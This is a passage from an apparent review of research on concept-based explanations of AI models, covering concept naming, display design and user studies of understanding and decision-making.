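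That rule used one piece of inside information, the number of marks on the inactive passages. A version without it still scored 0.902 on 500 further concepts, compared with 0.844 for the language models, although a smaller test on another model was inconclusive. So a score of 0.84 on these passages isn't, by itself, evidence that a name is good.

However, the language models don't seem to have used the number of marks. When Chen prepared new passages without the giveaway and reran one of the models, its score changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that published rankings of autoencoders were wrong. The practical advice is to report each score beside the best score that a rule ignoring the name could get, and to repeat the test with the names shuffled.

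Tests that compare correct names with shuffled ones are more encouraging. Chen had a commercial model called Jev predict how active 49 concepts would be on each token of ordinary web text, in passages prepared so that they didn't reveal where the activity was. The average correlation was 0.331 with the correct names and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. The names clearly contain information about when a concept is active. But a correlation of 0.33 is low, and a person who relied on the name alone would often be wrong about how active the concept was.

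A name can score well and still fail to describe the concept's effect on the output, as in earlier work that Chen cites. Chen also cites two 2026 studies in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, or given random directions, scored close to properly trained ones. A language model can evidently write a passable description of a direction that has no useful role, so a fluent name doesn't show a lay user that the model being explained relies on the concept.

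### Names that are too broad or hide two meanings

A naming model is usually given only the strongest examples of a concept, so it may produce a name that is too narrow or too broad for the rest. For example, a concept whose strongest examples are all about football injuries might also activate, more weakly, on injuries of any kind. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with this by sorting documents into groups by how strongly they activate the concept, including a group that doesn't activate it at all. A language model is given examples from across these groups and writes a description of up to 20 words. To test the description, the model must then use it to place 50 documents in the right groups. This is harder than telling the strongest examples from random text, and closer to what a user does when an explanation gives a concept a middling value.

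*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a comparable test for images, in which a model uses a description to predict which of two images activates the concept more. The researchers first removed concepts that were active almost everywhere or almost nowhere, or that responded more to backgrounds. This filtering makes sense for comparing ways of describing a concept, but the results would overstate how well the descriptions work in a product that displayed every concept its autoencoder produced.

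Very broad names are easy to defend because almost any example fits them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a filter that uses a language model instructed to be wary of descriptions such as "things", "terms" or "important words". The filter also rejects concepts whose examples mix unrelated meanings, even when the surrounding text looks similar. For example, a concept might respond to "bank" in passages about rivers and in passages about loans. The name "bank" would fit every example but mislead a loan officer, who would assume the concept had to do with money.

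Such a filter may also remove a concept that the model depends on, such as a mixture of hooked beaks and curved tools. A developer might prefer to see that concept with a warning attached. For lay users, a label such as "hooked shapes, often beaks" may be the best available, since it makes them less likely to expect a beak every time.

### Concepts without a word

Some concepts may have no good name in any language. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, so it may have found ideas that chess players never developed. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues searched its activations for such ideas. They kept the ones that a weaker version of the program could learn from example positions and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts,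 studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves on the new positions.

The four players improved without being given names for any of the concepts, which suggests that people can learn some concepts from examples alone. But they were among the strongest players in the world, and with so few of them, practice could account for some of the improvement. They could also have found better moves without all forming the same idea. A beginner shown the same positions probably wouldn't know which features of the board to look at. For lay users, examples without words therefore seem most promising when an untrained eye can already see the common feature, such as a texture or a shape. In medicine, unnamed concepts are more likely to help a specialist with time to study them than to help a patient.

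Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and models share new words. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. In their demonstrations, one new word lets a user control the length of the model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied. Users can test whether the model has learned a word by using it in a prompt, which is an advantage over a label that somebody attaches to a direction.

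People still have to learn what a coined word means, and that takes repeated use. Birdwatchers willingly learn terms such as "wingbars" because they will need them again. A frequent user of a writing assistant might learn a new word for a style in the same way. Someone who applies for one mortgage in ten years doesn't get that practice, and would learn less from a coined word in the bank's letter than from an imprecise ordinary one.

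## How many concepts to show and in what form

Even when every concept has a good name, a designer must still decide how many to show and whether to present them as words, numbers, pictures or controls. One large online experiment suggests that people cope best with far fewer concepts than most methods produce. There is less evidence about which form works best, and much of it comes from researchers' own impressions or from computer-science students.

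### What happens as the list grows

In an example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, the explanation of why a model called a photo a bedroom lists 37 objects with weights, from "bed" at +4.2 and "coffee table" at −1.5 down to "flower" at −0.1. Other methods draw on even longer lists. The 2020 concept bottleneck for birds has 112 concepts, another method has 660, and two methods that label units of a network choose from 1,197. A user wouldn't necessarily see all the concepts at once, but then somebody has to choose which ones to leave out.

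To find out how many concepts people can handle, the researchers recruited 125 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants rated their experience of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average, between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

Each participant saw photos of places, each with a list of concepts, and marked every concept as present or absent. As they did so, the page added up the weights and showed a running score for each of four kinds of scene. At the end, they guessed which of the four the model had chosen. The researchers used only photos for which marking every concept correctly would give the model's choice the highest score. Twenty-five participants worked with 8 concepts, 25 with 16, and 50 with 32. The remaining 25 saw no concepts, only ten example photos for each kind of scene.

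| What participants saw | Median time per photo | Concepts in the photo that they recognised | Model's choice identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and still missed more of the concepts. They spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept in the shortest list and 1.4 in the longest, so they may have been hurrying. The longer lists may also have included objects that are harder to spot, so length may explain only part of why people missed more. However, the task was easier in one respect for people with 32 concepts, who saw five photos instead of ten. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that the full set had proved too long and overwhelming.

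For the three concept groups, the last column gives the share of photos for which people's answers about the concepts gave the model's choice the highest score, not the share for which people guessed that choice themselves. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the answers were informative, but in more than a third of cases, recognition errors gave the wrong scene the highest score. Concepts did barely better than example photos, which took less time. Results varied so much from person to person that a gap of under five points could easily be due to chance.

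In the second part of the study, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts agreed with the model, and chose the length they preferred. The most popular length was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should contain no more than 32 concepts.

This is better treated as an upper limit than as a target. Nearly three quarters of participants preferred 16 concepts or fewer, and recognition was already worse with 16 than with 8. The limit is also based mainly on what participants said they preferred, since nobody had to work through a list of 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that developers who are debugging a model may accept a longer list to get a more accurate explanation.

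### What a short list leaves out

A short list is easier to read but usually less complete. In the bedroom example, the eight largest weights make up only about half of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs. The other half is spread over 29 objects, none with a weight above 0.8. Showing only the top eight would hide objects that could together outweigh some of those shown.

Participants were aware of this trade-off. Some chose 32 concepts because that explanation agreed with the model more often than the shorter ones. Others chose 16 because going up to 32 improved the agreement only slightly.

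One way to ease the conflict is to calculate with many concepts but display only a few. The screen could show the eight concepts that counted most for this photo, and then the combined effect of all the others. HU-MCD already calculates a remainder of this kind. The user still wouldn't know what the other concepts were, but would know whether they mattered.

Another way is to choose a task that needs only a few concepts. In *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) follow Ramaswamy's advice in a tool that explains how a classifier identifies wild bees. An entomologist reduced the differences between five species to three concepts: "fuzzy orange", "fuzzy yellow with black stripes" and "smooth shiny dark brown". For example, *Andrena fulva* is orange, while *Andrena bicolor* is orange and brown. The tool can add one picture of each concept, made by an image generator. Of the 34 people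 who used the explanations, 20 agreed that they had understood them without support.

With so few concepts, however, missing one can give two species the same description. Two of the five species have two of the traits each, and for both species the method usually detected only one trait with confidence. If the tool lists only "smooth shiny dark brown" for an *Andrena bicolor*, the description is the same as for *Andrena flavipes*. The researchers had also cut the number of species from 25 to five after early experiments. An app that covered all the bees in a region would need more concepts, and its designers would again have to choose which ones to show.

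### Words, weights and bar charts

A list of named concepts with weights is the most direct display, and people seem to like it. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the interviews with Merlin users as evidence that people prefer concepts to heat maps and example photos, because concepts resemble the way people reason and explain. Chiaburu and colleagues instead conclude from the same interviews that users want practical information that helps them work with the AI more than they want technical details.

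Both lessons fit the birdwatchers' reactions, since they could check the traits against their own photos and at least one of them found the weights confusing. But the birdwatchers were giving opinions about mock-ups, and in the online experiment, where people had a task to do, example photos worked almost as well as concepts.

A reader who sees only a list has to find each trait in the photo, work out the scale of the weights and add them up. The page in Ramaswamy's experiment did the adding, so its results may overstate how well people can use lists that leave the adding to them. Negative weights are particularly easy to misread. "Coffee table −1.5" means that a coffee table counts against "bedroom", but if the photo doesn't contain one, the weight has no effect on the result. A lay user might reasonably think the model had detected a coffee table.

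Bar charts make weights easier to compare but don't show why those weights matter. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, when they applied ACE to classifiers that detect skin cancer in microscope images of tissue. They deliberately introduced flaws into the training data and checked whether the explanations would reveal them.

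In one experiment, researchers halved the chance that a classifier would be shown tumour tissue during training, then charted how strongly each concept counted towards "cancerous" or "non-cancerous". Every significant concept counted towards "cancerous" in a properly trained classifier, but four out of five counted towards "non-cancerous" in the flawed one.

Readers can recognise this as a fault only if they know how pathologists diagnose the disease. Otherwise, they just see several tall bars. Pathologists look for up to seven signs of this cancer, and none of them is a sign of healthy tissue, because healthy tissue in one part of an image doesn't rule out a tumour in another. A classifier that relies mostly on healthy tissue therefore doesn't work the way a pathologist would.

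Even someone who noticed the fault couldn't have identified its cause, because the chart looked much the same when the researchers instead left out slides showing a deep layer of the skin. They concluded that the charts technically contained all the information needed to detect the flaws but seemed abstract and unintuitive. This was their own impression, and they didn't test the charts on users. But the team included people from a hospital dermatology department, and a reader with less medical training would probably not find the charts easier.

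Sauter and colleagues contrast their charts with those in earlier work on everyday photos, where the concepts were colours or simple textures such as stripes. Anyone can judge whether stripes should matter for identifying a zebra. In pathology, people need training to understand both the concepts and the diagnoses, so a chart that works well for everyday photos may not work for tissue images.

### Examples, crops and highlighted regions

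Pictures can reveal a flaw that would be hard to see in a chart. When Sauter and colleagues put a small red square in the corner of every cancer image, ACE returned a concept whose examples all showed a red square. A person can see that a classifier shouldn't rely on the square without knowing any pathology.

Other examples have something in common that a viewer is unlikely to think of. In another experiment, the melanoma images came from one collection and the rest from another, with different staining and scanning, so the classifier could tell the two apart by colouring alone. ACE found a concept that reflected this, but its examples showed cells of various shapes and textures, and the link was hard to see. The researchers confirmed it by listing each example's class. A user seeing the same pictures in a finished product wouldn't have that list.

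Cropping an example also removes its surroundings. If a classifier used only the centre of each image, a row of crops wouldn't show it, because the viewer can't tell where in the image each crop came from. Sauter and colleagues left out an experiment on that kind of flaw for this reason and recommend heat maps for such flaws.

An alternative is to show the whole image and highlight the region that activated the concept. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. FaCT is an image classifier that makes its predictions from the concepts in a sparse autoencoder. Its design allows a concept's activation to be divided exactly among the image's pixels, so the highlighting shows what actually activated the concept.

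The researchers picked 200 concepts at random, half from an early layer of the network and half from a late one. They illustrated each concept with the ten images that activated it most, in one version with highlighting and one without. Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable the concepts were from 1 to 5, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept.

Highlighting helped most with concepts from the early layer, which often represent simple patterns instead of objects. Early-layer concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlighting rose by about half a point on average. The largest increases included 3 points for an image's background and 2.5 for upward curves. Without highlighting, a viewer looks at the main object in each photo and may never consider what is behind it.

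The average gain is probably a little too high. Only about four people rated each version, so some concepts must have had low scores by chance, and those would tend to score higher with new raters whatever the display. The ratings also record whether people felt a concept was interpretable. Raters didn't have to say what the concept was, so someone who was confident but wrong about it could still give it a 5.

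Highlighting can, however, correct a wrong guess about a concept. In their instructions to the volunteers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues included a set of images that all seemed to share the colour black. The highlighting didn't cover the whole black area, which showed that the concept wasn't "black". A viewer who saw only the images would have had no reason to doubt that it was. As with any heat map, the viewer still has to decide which property of the highlighted area matters.

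A name next to the highlighted region removes some of this doubt. *HuTCH*, by Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, uses this combination to teach volunteers who collect pollinator data to tell bees from wasps. An expert chose two concepts, body hair for bees and a narrow "pinch waist" for wasps. A classifier decides which insect is in the photo, and HuTCH then highlights the region that best matches that insect's concept. The learner sees only one concept at a time and has no weights to interpret.

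This suits people like the Merlin users who hoped to learn to identify birds by themselves, but it is more a lesson than an explanation of the classifier. HuTCH looks for hair in every photo that the classifier labels as a bee, even if the classifier relied on the flower in the background. If the classifier mistakes a wasp for a bee, the learner will see a highlight on whichever part of the wasp looks most like hair.

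HuTCH's intended users also took no part in the evaluation. Mirhaji and colleagues compared its highlights on 120 photos with those of a human expert, dividing the area marked by both HuTCH and the expert by the total area marked by either. HuTCH's best average was 0.31, compared with 0.21 for a heat map, so its highlights were closer to the expert's but still covered a rather different area. Whether a beginner would learn more from these highlights than from a page in a field guide remains untested.

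### Tools for exploring concepts

All these displays present a fixed explanation. Other tools let users search a large collection of concepts and choose what to examine. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) suggested that non-experts made little use of concepts because it was hard to generate them automatically for a whole network and to organise them so that people could navigate them. The tool it introduced was an attempt to solve both problems.

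The tool uses ACE, which found 1,211 concepts in 143 classes of everyday photos. An early version showed each concept as a dot on a map, but the dots overlapped and were hard to select. The final version gives every concept its own hexagon and draws borders around groups of similar ones. When a user selects a class, the tool lists its concepts in order of influence, with five image patches for each. A coloured grid beside the list shows each concept's influence in individual photos, and the user can open a photo to see the concepts outlined.

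Although the tool is for non-experts, nine of the ten people who tested it were graduate students in computer science, and the tenth was a data analyst. None specialised in deep learning or had heard of concept-based explanations, but they had far more technical training than most patients or birdwatchers. They worked on a 30-inch monitor after a guided introduction, and the sessions averaged 86 minutes. A bank customer who wants to know why an application was rejected is unlikely to spend that long.

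The participants generally found the tool easy to learn and use. Two of them noticed that some photos labelled "tiger cat" actually showed tigers, a useful finding for whoever maintains the training data. But some concepts had no visible theme, and people struggled to make sense of them. Four of the ten participants also had trouble connecting a concept with its region in a photo. Huang and colleagues attribute the meaningless concepts to automatic extraction and see no easy way to avoid them.

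Participants also had questions that the tool couldn't answer. One asked why the lettering "police" counted against the class "police van", and another why photos with strongly favourable concepts could still end up in the wrong class. A conversational interface would let people ask such questions in their own words instead of searching through panels. They would still have to think of the right question, and someone who didn't suspect that the tigers were mislabelled probably wouldn't ask about it. They would also have to judge whether the answer came from the classifier's calculations or was just a plausible explanation made up by the language model that wrote it.

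Tools for sparse autoencoders have many more concepts to organise. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) works with one of Google's Gemma 2 language models and has 16,384 entries for each of the model's 26 layers, or about 426,000 in all. That is too many to display usefully at once, so the user starts with a search. If she types "plant", ConceptViz suggests a more precise query, shows which layers have entries with matching descriptions and places the entries on a map. She can then open an entry and compare its description with the passages that activate it. In one demonstration, an entry whose description was about plants also responded strongly to "plant" in the sense of a factory.

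ConceptViz also lets users strengthen or suppress an entry and see how the model's writing changes. With a prompt about a beautiful garden, strengthening the plant entry led to more text about plants, and suppressing it moved the text towards surroundings and feelings. This tests whether the entry affects the output, which its name and examples can't show. But the user has to compare several texts and decide whether the concept explains the difference. One participant said it sometimes took several attempts to learn anything useful.

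A slider would be simpler to read in a concept bottleneck model. A bird app's user could lower the value for "black wings" and see whether the predicted species changed. She would need to know which concept to adjust and which combinations of traits occur in real birds. She would also have to trust that the slider changed only the trait named on its label, which it doesn't if the concept's value carries hidden information.

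Twelve undergraduate and master's students in computer science tested ConceptViz. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the entry most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a topic of their own. On a five-point scale, they rated the tool an average of 4.33 for how easy it was to learn and 4.67 for whether they would use it again. Li and colleagues don't report how many participants found a suitable entry.

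ConceptViz is for experts, so its participants were closer to the intended users than ConceptExplainer's were. Their ratings are weak evidence of how non-experts would manage. One student thought language-model enthusiasts might enjoy the tool, but also suggested adding a diagram of how such a model is built. Another pointed out that choosing a layer requires knowing that lower layers tend to detect concrete patterns and higher ones abstract ideas. A lay user would have to learn this before searching.

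## What people infer from the concepts they are shown

A user can like an explanation, or feel that it has made a model clear, and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. Suppose a bird app identifies an egret and lists "long beak" and "white body". A user may enjoy the list or say that she now understands how the app works. To test whether she does, a researcher has to ask her a question with a correct answer, such as whether the app would still identify the bird as an egret if a leaf covered the beak. The students' high marks for ConceptViz show that they liked the tool, and the FaCT volunteers' ratings show how clear the concepts seemed to them, but neither result measures whether they could have answered such a question.

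### Felt and actual understanding

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. Explanations usually made people feel they understood the model better, as measured by their agreement with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". The results were mixed when researchers tested understanding with tasks that had right and wrong answers.

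The review also distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the explanation. Intruder tests, and the task in which Grobrügge's participants matched image regions to concepts, measure only whether people recognise a concept, not whether they know how the model uses it. Of the handful of papers on concepts in the review, four tested this kind of recognition, and only one is classified as testing understanding of the model.

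Clinicians can misjudge their own understanding too. In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 clinicians about AI analyses of eye scans used to look for complications of cancer drugs. According to a review by Ud Din and colleagues, who rate the study as having a low risk of bias, the clinicians' comprehension varied across six types of output, and they often overestimated it. The review describes all 27 as ophthalmologists, but the study's abstract lists ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists.

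The six outputs do not appear to have included concepts. Ud Din and colleagues list the study under saliency maps, a kind of heat map, and influence functions, which trace a prediction to training examples, but not under any concept-based method. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust self-ratings, but it isn't evidence that doctors misread concepts. It also casts some doubt on a more encouraging figure in the same review, that 25 of the 33 studies that directly measured clinicians' understanding had positive results. Some of those studies set comprehension tasks, but many asked clinicians to rate how clear the explanation was.

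### Judging an AI by its image snippets

*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) examined how people interpret concepts that fit a picture only roughly. Thirty-three people recruited through a German university judged an AI that rated railway scenes as dangerous or not dangerous. The AI was imaginary, and Müller wrote its decisions and assembled its explanations by hand to control how closely each explanation matched the photo.

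Every participant saw 60 photos of people near railway tracks. For each photo, they first said whether they agreed with the AI's decision. They then saw a heat map over the person and five snippets from other images, under the heading "This is what the AI has seen". They rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100, gave the concept a short label and explained their rating. There were five kinds of snippet set:

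| Snippet set | Snippets for a photo of someone walking on the tracks | Average rating, all photos |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on the tracks, some walking and some standing | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, only some of them on the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothing, with no tracks | 31.9 |

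Müller hypothesised that people would rate the generalisation sets as highly as the precise sets, and higher than sets with wrong actions, wrong relations or irrelevant features. An AI that groups people on the tracks together, whatever they are doing there, seems to have identified what makes the scene dangerous, while one that mistakes walking for standing has made an error, even if a minor one.

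The first two predictions failed. Generalisation scored eight points below precise sets and was not significantly different from wrong actions. The other two held, because people rated the AI much lower when its snippets ignored the tracks. When the AI called a scene "not dangerous" and participants agreed, snippets with the wrong relation to the tracks did no better than snippets that matched only the clothing (48.9 and 50.5).

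The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision. When they agreed, even the irrelevant sets averaged 44.3 for "dangerous" and 50.5 for "not dangerous", higher than the precise sets did when they disagreed (40.7 and 33.1). That is a reasonable way to judge how well an AI has done its job, but it makes the ratings a poor measure of whether people understood the explanation.

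The labels are more informative about what people saw. For the four kinds of set that showed tracks, participants mentioned the person's relation to the tracks in 87% to 96% of labels. They mentioned actions in 56% of labels for precise sets and in 35% to 37% for the three imprecise kinds, so many may never have noticed that the actions varied. For the irrelevant sets, they named a surface feature such as clothing in only 42% of labels, and some wrote just "person" or "man". If a real model had relied on red coats, more than half of these labels would have left that out. However, participants had to keep labels short and may have noticed more than they wrote.

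Some participants did notice variety within a set, but nearly always treated it as a fault. They complained that snippets were inconsistent or didn't match the photo closely enough, and nobody complained that the match was too close. Some rated the AI lower because the photo showed a man and the snippets included women or children. Müller suggests that participants may have thought the AI's job was to find the most similar images possible. The introductory video may have encouraged this idea, because it included the match between snippets and photo among the things their ratings could reflect. Alternatively, the precise sets may already have had about the right amount of variety, since they showed different people in different clothes and places.

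### The trouble with uniform examples

Many concept methods aim for coherence, and researchers usually treat a high score on an intruder test as a sign of quality. By that standard, five snippets of people standing on the tracks make a better concept than five snippets of people doing different things there, even when the photo being explained shows someone walking. Yet the varied set may better represent a model that has learned to detect people on the tracks regardless of what they are doing. A developer who tuned a method only for coherence would favour the uniform set, and ratings like those in the railway study would not reveal the problem.

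A method could instead choose varied examples and tell the user what they have in common. Müller proposes adding a phrase such as "being on tracks", which might help people see the shared idea. Another proposal is to explain beforehand that an AI needs to generalise, because one that fits its training examples too closely will fail on new ones. The study tested neither proposal. The phrase would have to be accurate, since a wrong one could make a random mixture of snippets look like a sensible generalisation.

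The results may not apply to professionals, because the participants were novices. Train drivers habitually pay attention to people's actions and body language, so they might object more to a wrong action. The generalisation sets were also mixed. Some varied the action, and others varied the surroundings or the reason a person couldn't see the train. No set showed the same wrong relation to the tracks five times, so the study can't show whether people distinguish variety from systematic error in the feature they care about most.

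A more basic limit is that the experiment used no real AI. Real extraction methods would probably produce messier errors than those in the hand-made sets. Participants also could not be right or wrong about how the AI worked, because there was no model behind the snippets. The experiment measured how they judged an AI from its snippets. Testing whether they understood one would require a model whose behaviour they could try to predict.

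### Predicting what the model will do

The usual test of this kind is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for a given input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) contrasts it with counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version. The question about the egret's covered beak tests counterfactual simulation. Rong and colleagues describe several variants, including one in which people predict when the model will be wrong.

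The first such tests used people as the predictors. Colin and colleagues' *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) is an early example that later researchers often cite. Because human studies are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models instead. *ConSim* (2025) describes a procedure for testing concept-based explanations with either kind of predictor. The predictor first reads a description of the task, sometimes with an overview of the concepts that the model being explained uses for each class. It then studies examples with that model's predictions, sometimes with an explanation of each. Finally, it predicts the model's outputs on new examples without explanations, and its score is the share it gets right.

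A high score doesn't always mean that the explanations helped. Someone who knows that a film review is positive can guess that a decent classifier will call it positive. In the human test of ECO-Concept, for instance, Sun and colleagues chose texts on which the classifiers were 80% to 90% accurate, so a participant who ignored the explanations and classified every text correctly would have scored 80% to 90%.

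Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, reduced this problem by testing equal numbers of texts that the classifier had got right and wrong. The score is then

score = ½a + ½b

where *a* is the share of the classifier's correct answers that the predictor matches and *b* is the share of its errors. A predictor that always gives the true answer has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and scores 0.5. Yet language models that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even with *a* = 1, that requires them to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. They had seen no explanations and none of the classifier's predictions, so they had presumably found the same texts misleading.

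Poché and colleagues compared concepts from a sparse autoencoder, feature attributions from LIME and explanations written by a language model. With the main predictor, concepts and attributions both gave small but statistically reliable gains. Two other predictors showed a similar pattern, with the clearest gains from concepts, but a fourth showed the reverse. Overall, concepts had a slight advantage over attributions, but this was tested only on text, and the gains were small compared with the variation between experiments.

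The content of the concepts sometimes made no difference. In one test on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while an older factorisation method offered only "Ph.D.", "Professor" and similar words as evidence against it. Predictors averaged 0.712 with either method, probably because they already knew enough about dentists. Explanations helped most when the classes were easily confused, such as anger and annoyance.

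Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation whose only concept was the name of the predicted class. It gave no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat all the real methods because it revealed that Class 1 meant "surgeon". They recommend including a dummy explanation like this in any test with hidden class names and using more examples of the classifier's errors.

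Language models may not use explanations as people do, so the models' small gains don't show that people would gain as little. But people also know what dentists do, so a human test needs the same precautions. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people given a list of concepts did little better than those who saw only example photos.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a human study of attribution, suggests that correct explanations aren't always enough for people to predict a model. Participants took an online prediction test with artificial explanations of known correctness. Their accuracy fell with moderately less correct explanations, and was near chance when the explanations were 70% or 55% correct. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well. A similar test of concepts would have to vary their faithfulness while keeping their names and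 examples equally clear, because people could fail to predict the model if the concepts were unfaithful or if they were unclear.

### Reading more than the explanation says

A person may read every number in an explanation correctly and then use the explanation to answer a question it doesn't address. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied this in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. The interviews used a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit and gave one applicant, "Alex", a score of 31.

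Participants saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time. A feature attribution showed how much each fact about him had raised or lowered it. A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest changes that would produce a better score. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how changing one fact would affect the score if the others stayed the same. For each explanation, participants answered four questions, such as which facts had mattered most and what would happen if one of them increased. None of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four.

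People mostly answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they seldom said so and instead filled the gap with an assumption. Four of the nine people thought they could tell from a fact's negative contribution whether to raise or lower it, although a value can count against an applicant even when a higher one would be no better. Seven assumed that the facts in the smallest set of changes had mattered most to the original score. All nine ranked the facts by the shape or steepness of the curves and applied Alex's curves to other applicants.

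Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because readers need details that the explanation hides. (This is unrelated to leakage in concept bottleneck models.) Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably help. One person who had wrongly ranked the facts from the curves saw a similar ranking in the attribution and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. A chatbot that answered each question with a more suitable explanation also left many mistakes uncorrected, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong.

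### Correcting readers through conversation

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that adds this missing step. It works out what the user wants to know and checks that against a written record of what the current explanation can show, how it is made, and its limits. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why and offers one that can. For example, it might explain that a steep curve shows how the score responds to changes in a fact, not how much that fact contributed to the current score, and then show the attribution.

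Xuan and colleagues tested it online with 316 people, using only feature attribution and ICE curves. Each person saw one of the two types. A third of them had just the explanation and a brief note, a third had a chatbot that explained its limits, and a third had the full Navigator. Those with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of these, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people answered correctly:

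| Help received | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People with the Navigator also did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell". Their accuracy for attribution rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. But they still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions, right after a session designed to teach them the explanation's limits. They spent about six minutes longer on the study than people without a chatbot, and no comparison group spent that extra time studying the explanation alone.

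The participants' opinions again indicated little about what they had learned. With the Navigator, they recognised more than twice the share of unanswerable questions, but they didn't find the explanations significantly easier to understand. With attribution, people whose chatbot only explained the limits understood those limits better than people without a chatbot, yet rated the explanation as less detailed. A company that chose between these designs by asking users whether the explanation was detailed enough might have rejected the chatbot that improved their understanding.

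Neither the interviews nor the online study included concept-based explanations. A list of weighted concepts looks much like a feature attribution, so people might make similar mistakes with it. Someone who reads that "white body" counted towards "egret" could conclude that a whiter bird would score higher, or that the app relies on white bodies in every photo of an egret.

Correcting those readers would be harder than correcting the credit applicants. Xuan and colleagues could write down the limits of attribution and ICE curves in advance, because those limits follow from how the methods work. An extracted concept also has its own limits. If a concept named "beak" responds only to hooked beaks, a chatbot can warn users about this only if someone has already discovered it.

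## Whether concepts help people make better decisions

A user can understand a list of concepts and still misidentify the bird, so researchers also need to test whether concepts improve decisions. Few have done so. In the experiments so far, concepts have sometimes helped people a little, but much of the improvement over working alone came from seeing the AI's answer.

### What to compare

Suppose people identify 73% of birds correctly by themselves and 82% with an app that gives its answer and a list of concepts, in this case the bird's traits. The improvement may come entirely from the answer, because an accurate answer is useful without reasons. To measure what the concepts contribute, researchers need another group that sees only the answer. If the app also lets users change the concepts, researchers need a group that sees the same concepts but can't change them, to test whether being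 able to change them matters.

Average accuracy can also hide two opposite effects. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who always copies its answer will score 80%. To do better, people have to reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones. An explanation that made every answer more convincing would help people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so researchers need to report the two cases separately.

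### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, made all these comparisons in two studies with a total of 705 people. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items, eight of which a concept bottleneck model had classified correctly. Participants received no feedback, and the five most accurate in each group won £5.

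Some people worked unaided and others saw the model's answer. A third group also saw six concepts in boxes, blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. The last group could click a box to switch the concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the sparrow concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat".

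| Help received | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three groups that had help did better than the unaided group, and the three didn't differ significantly from one another. Five of the seven points gained came from the answer alone.

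In the sparrow task, neither concept group did significantly better than the answer-only group, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the concepts. Concepts look better in the comparison with the unaided group, because both concept groups did significantly better than that group and the answer-only group did not. Across the two tasks, the concept groups scored two to four points higher than the answer-only group. A benefit of that size could be real but hard to confirm with about 90 people in each group.

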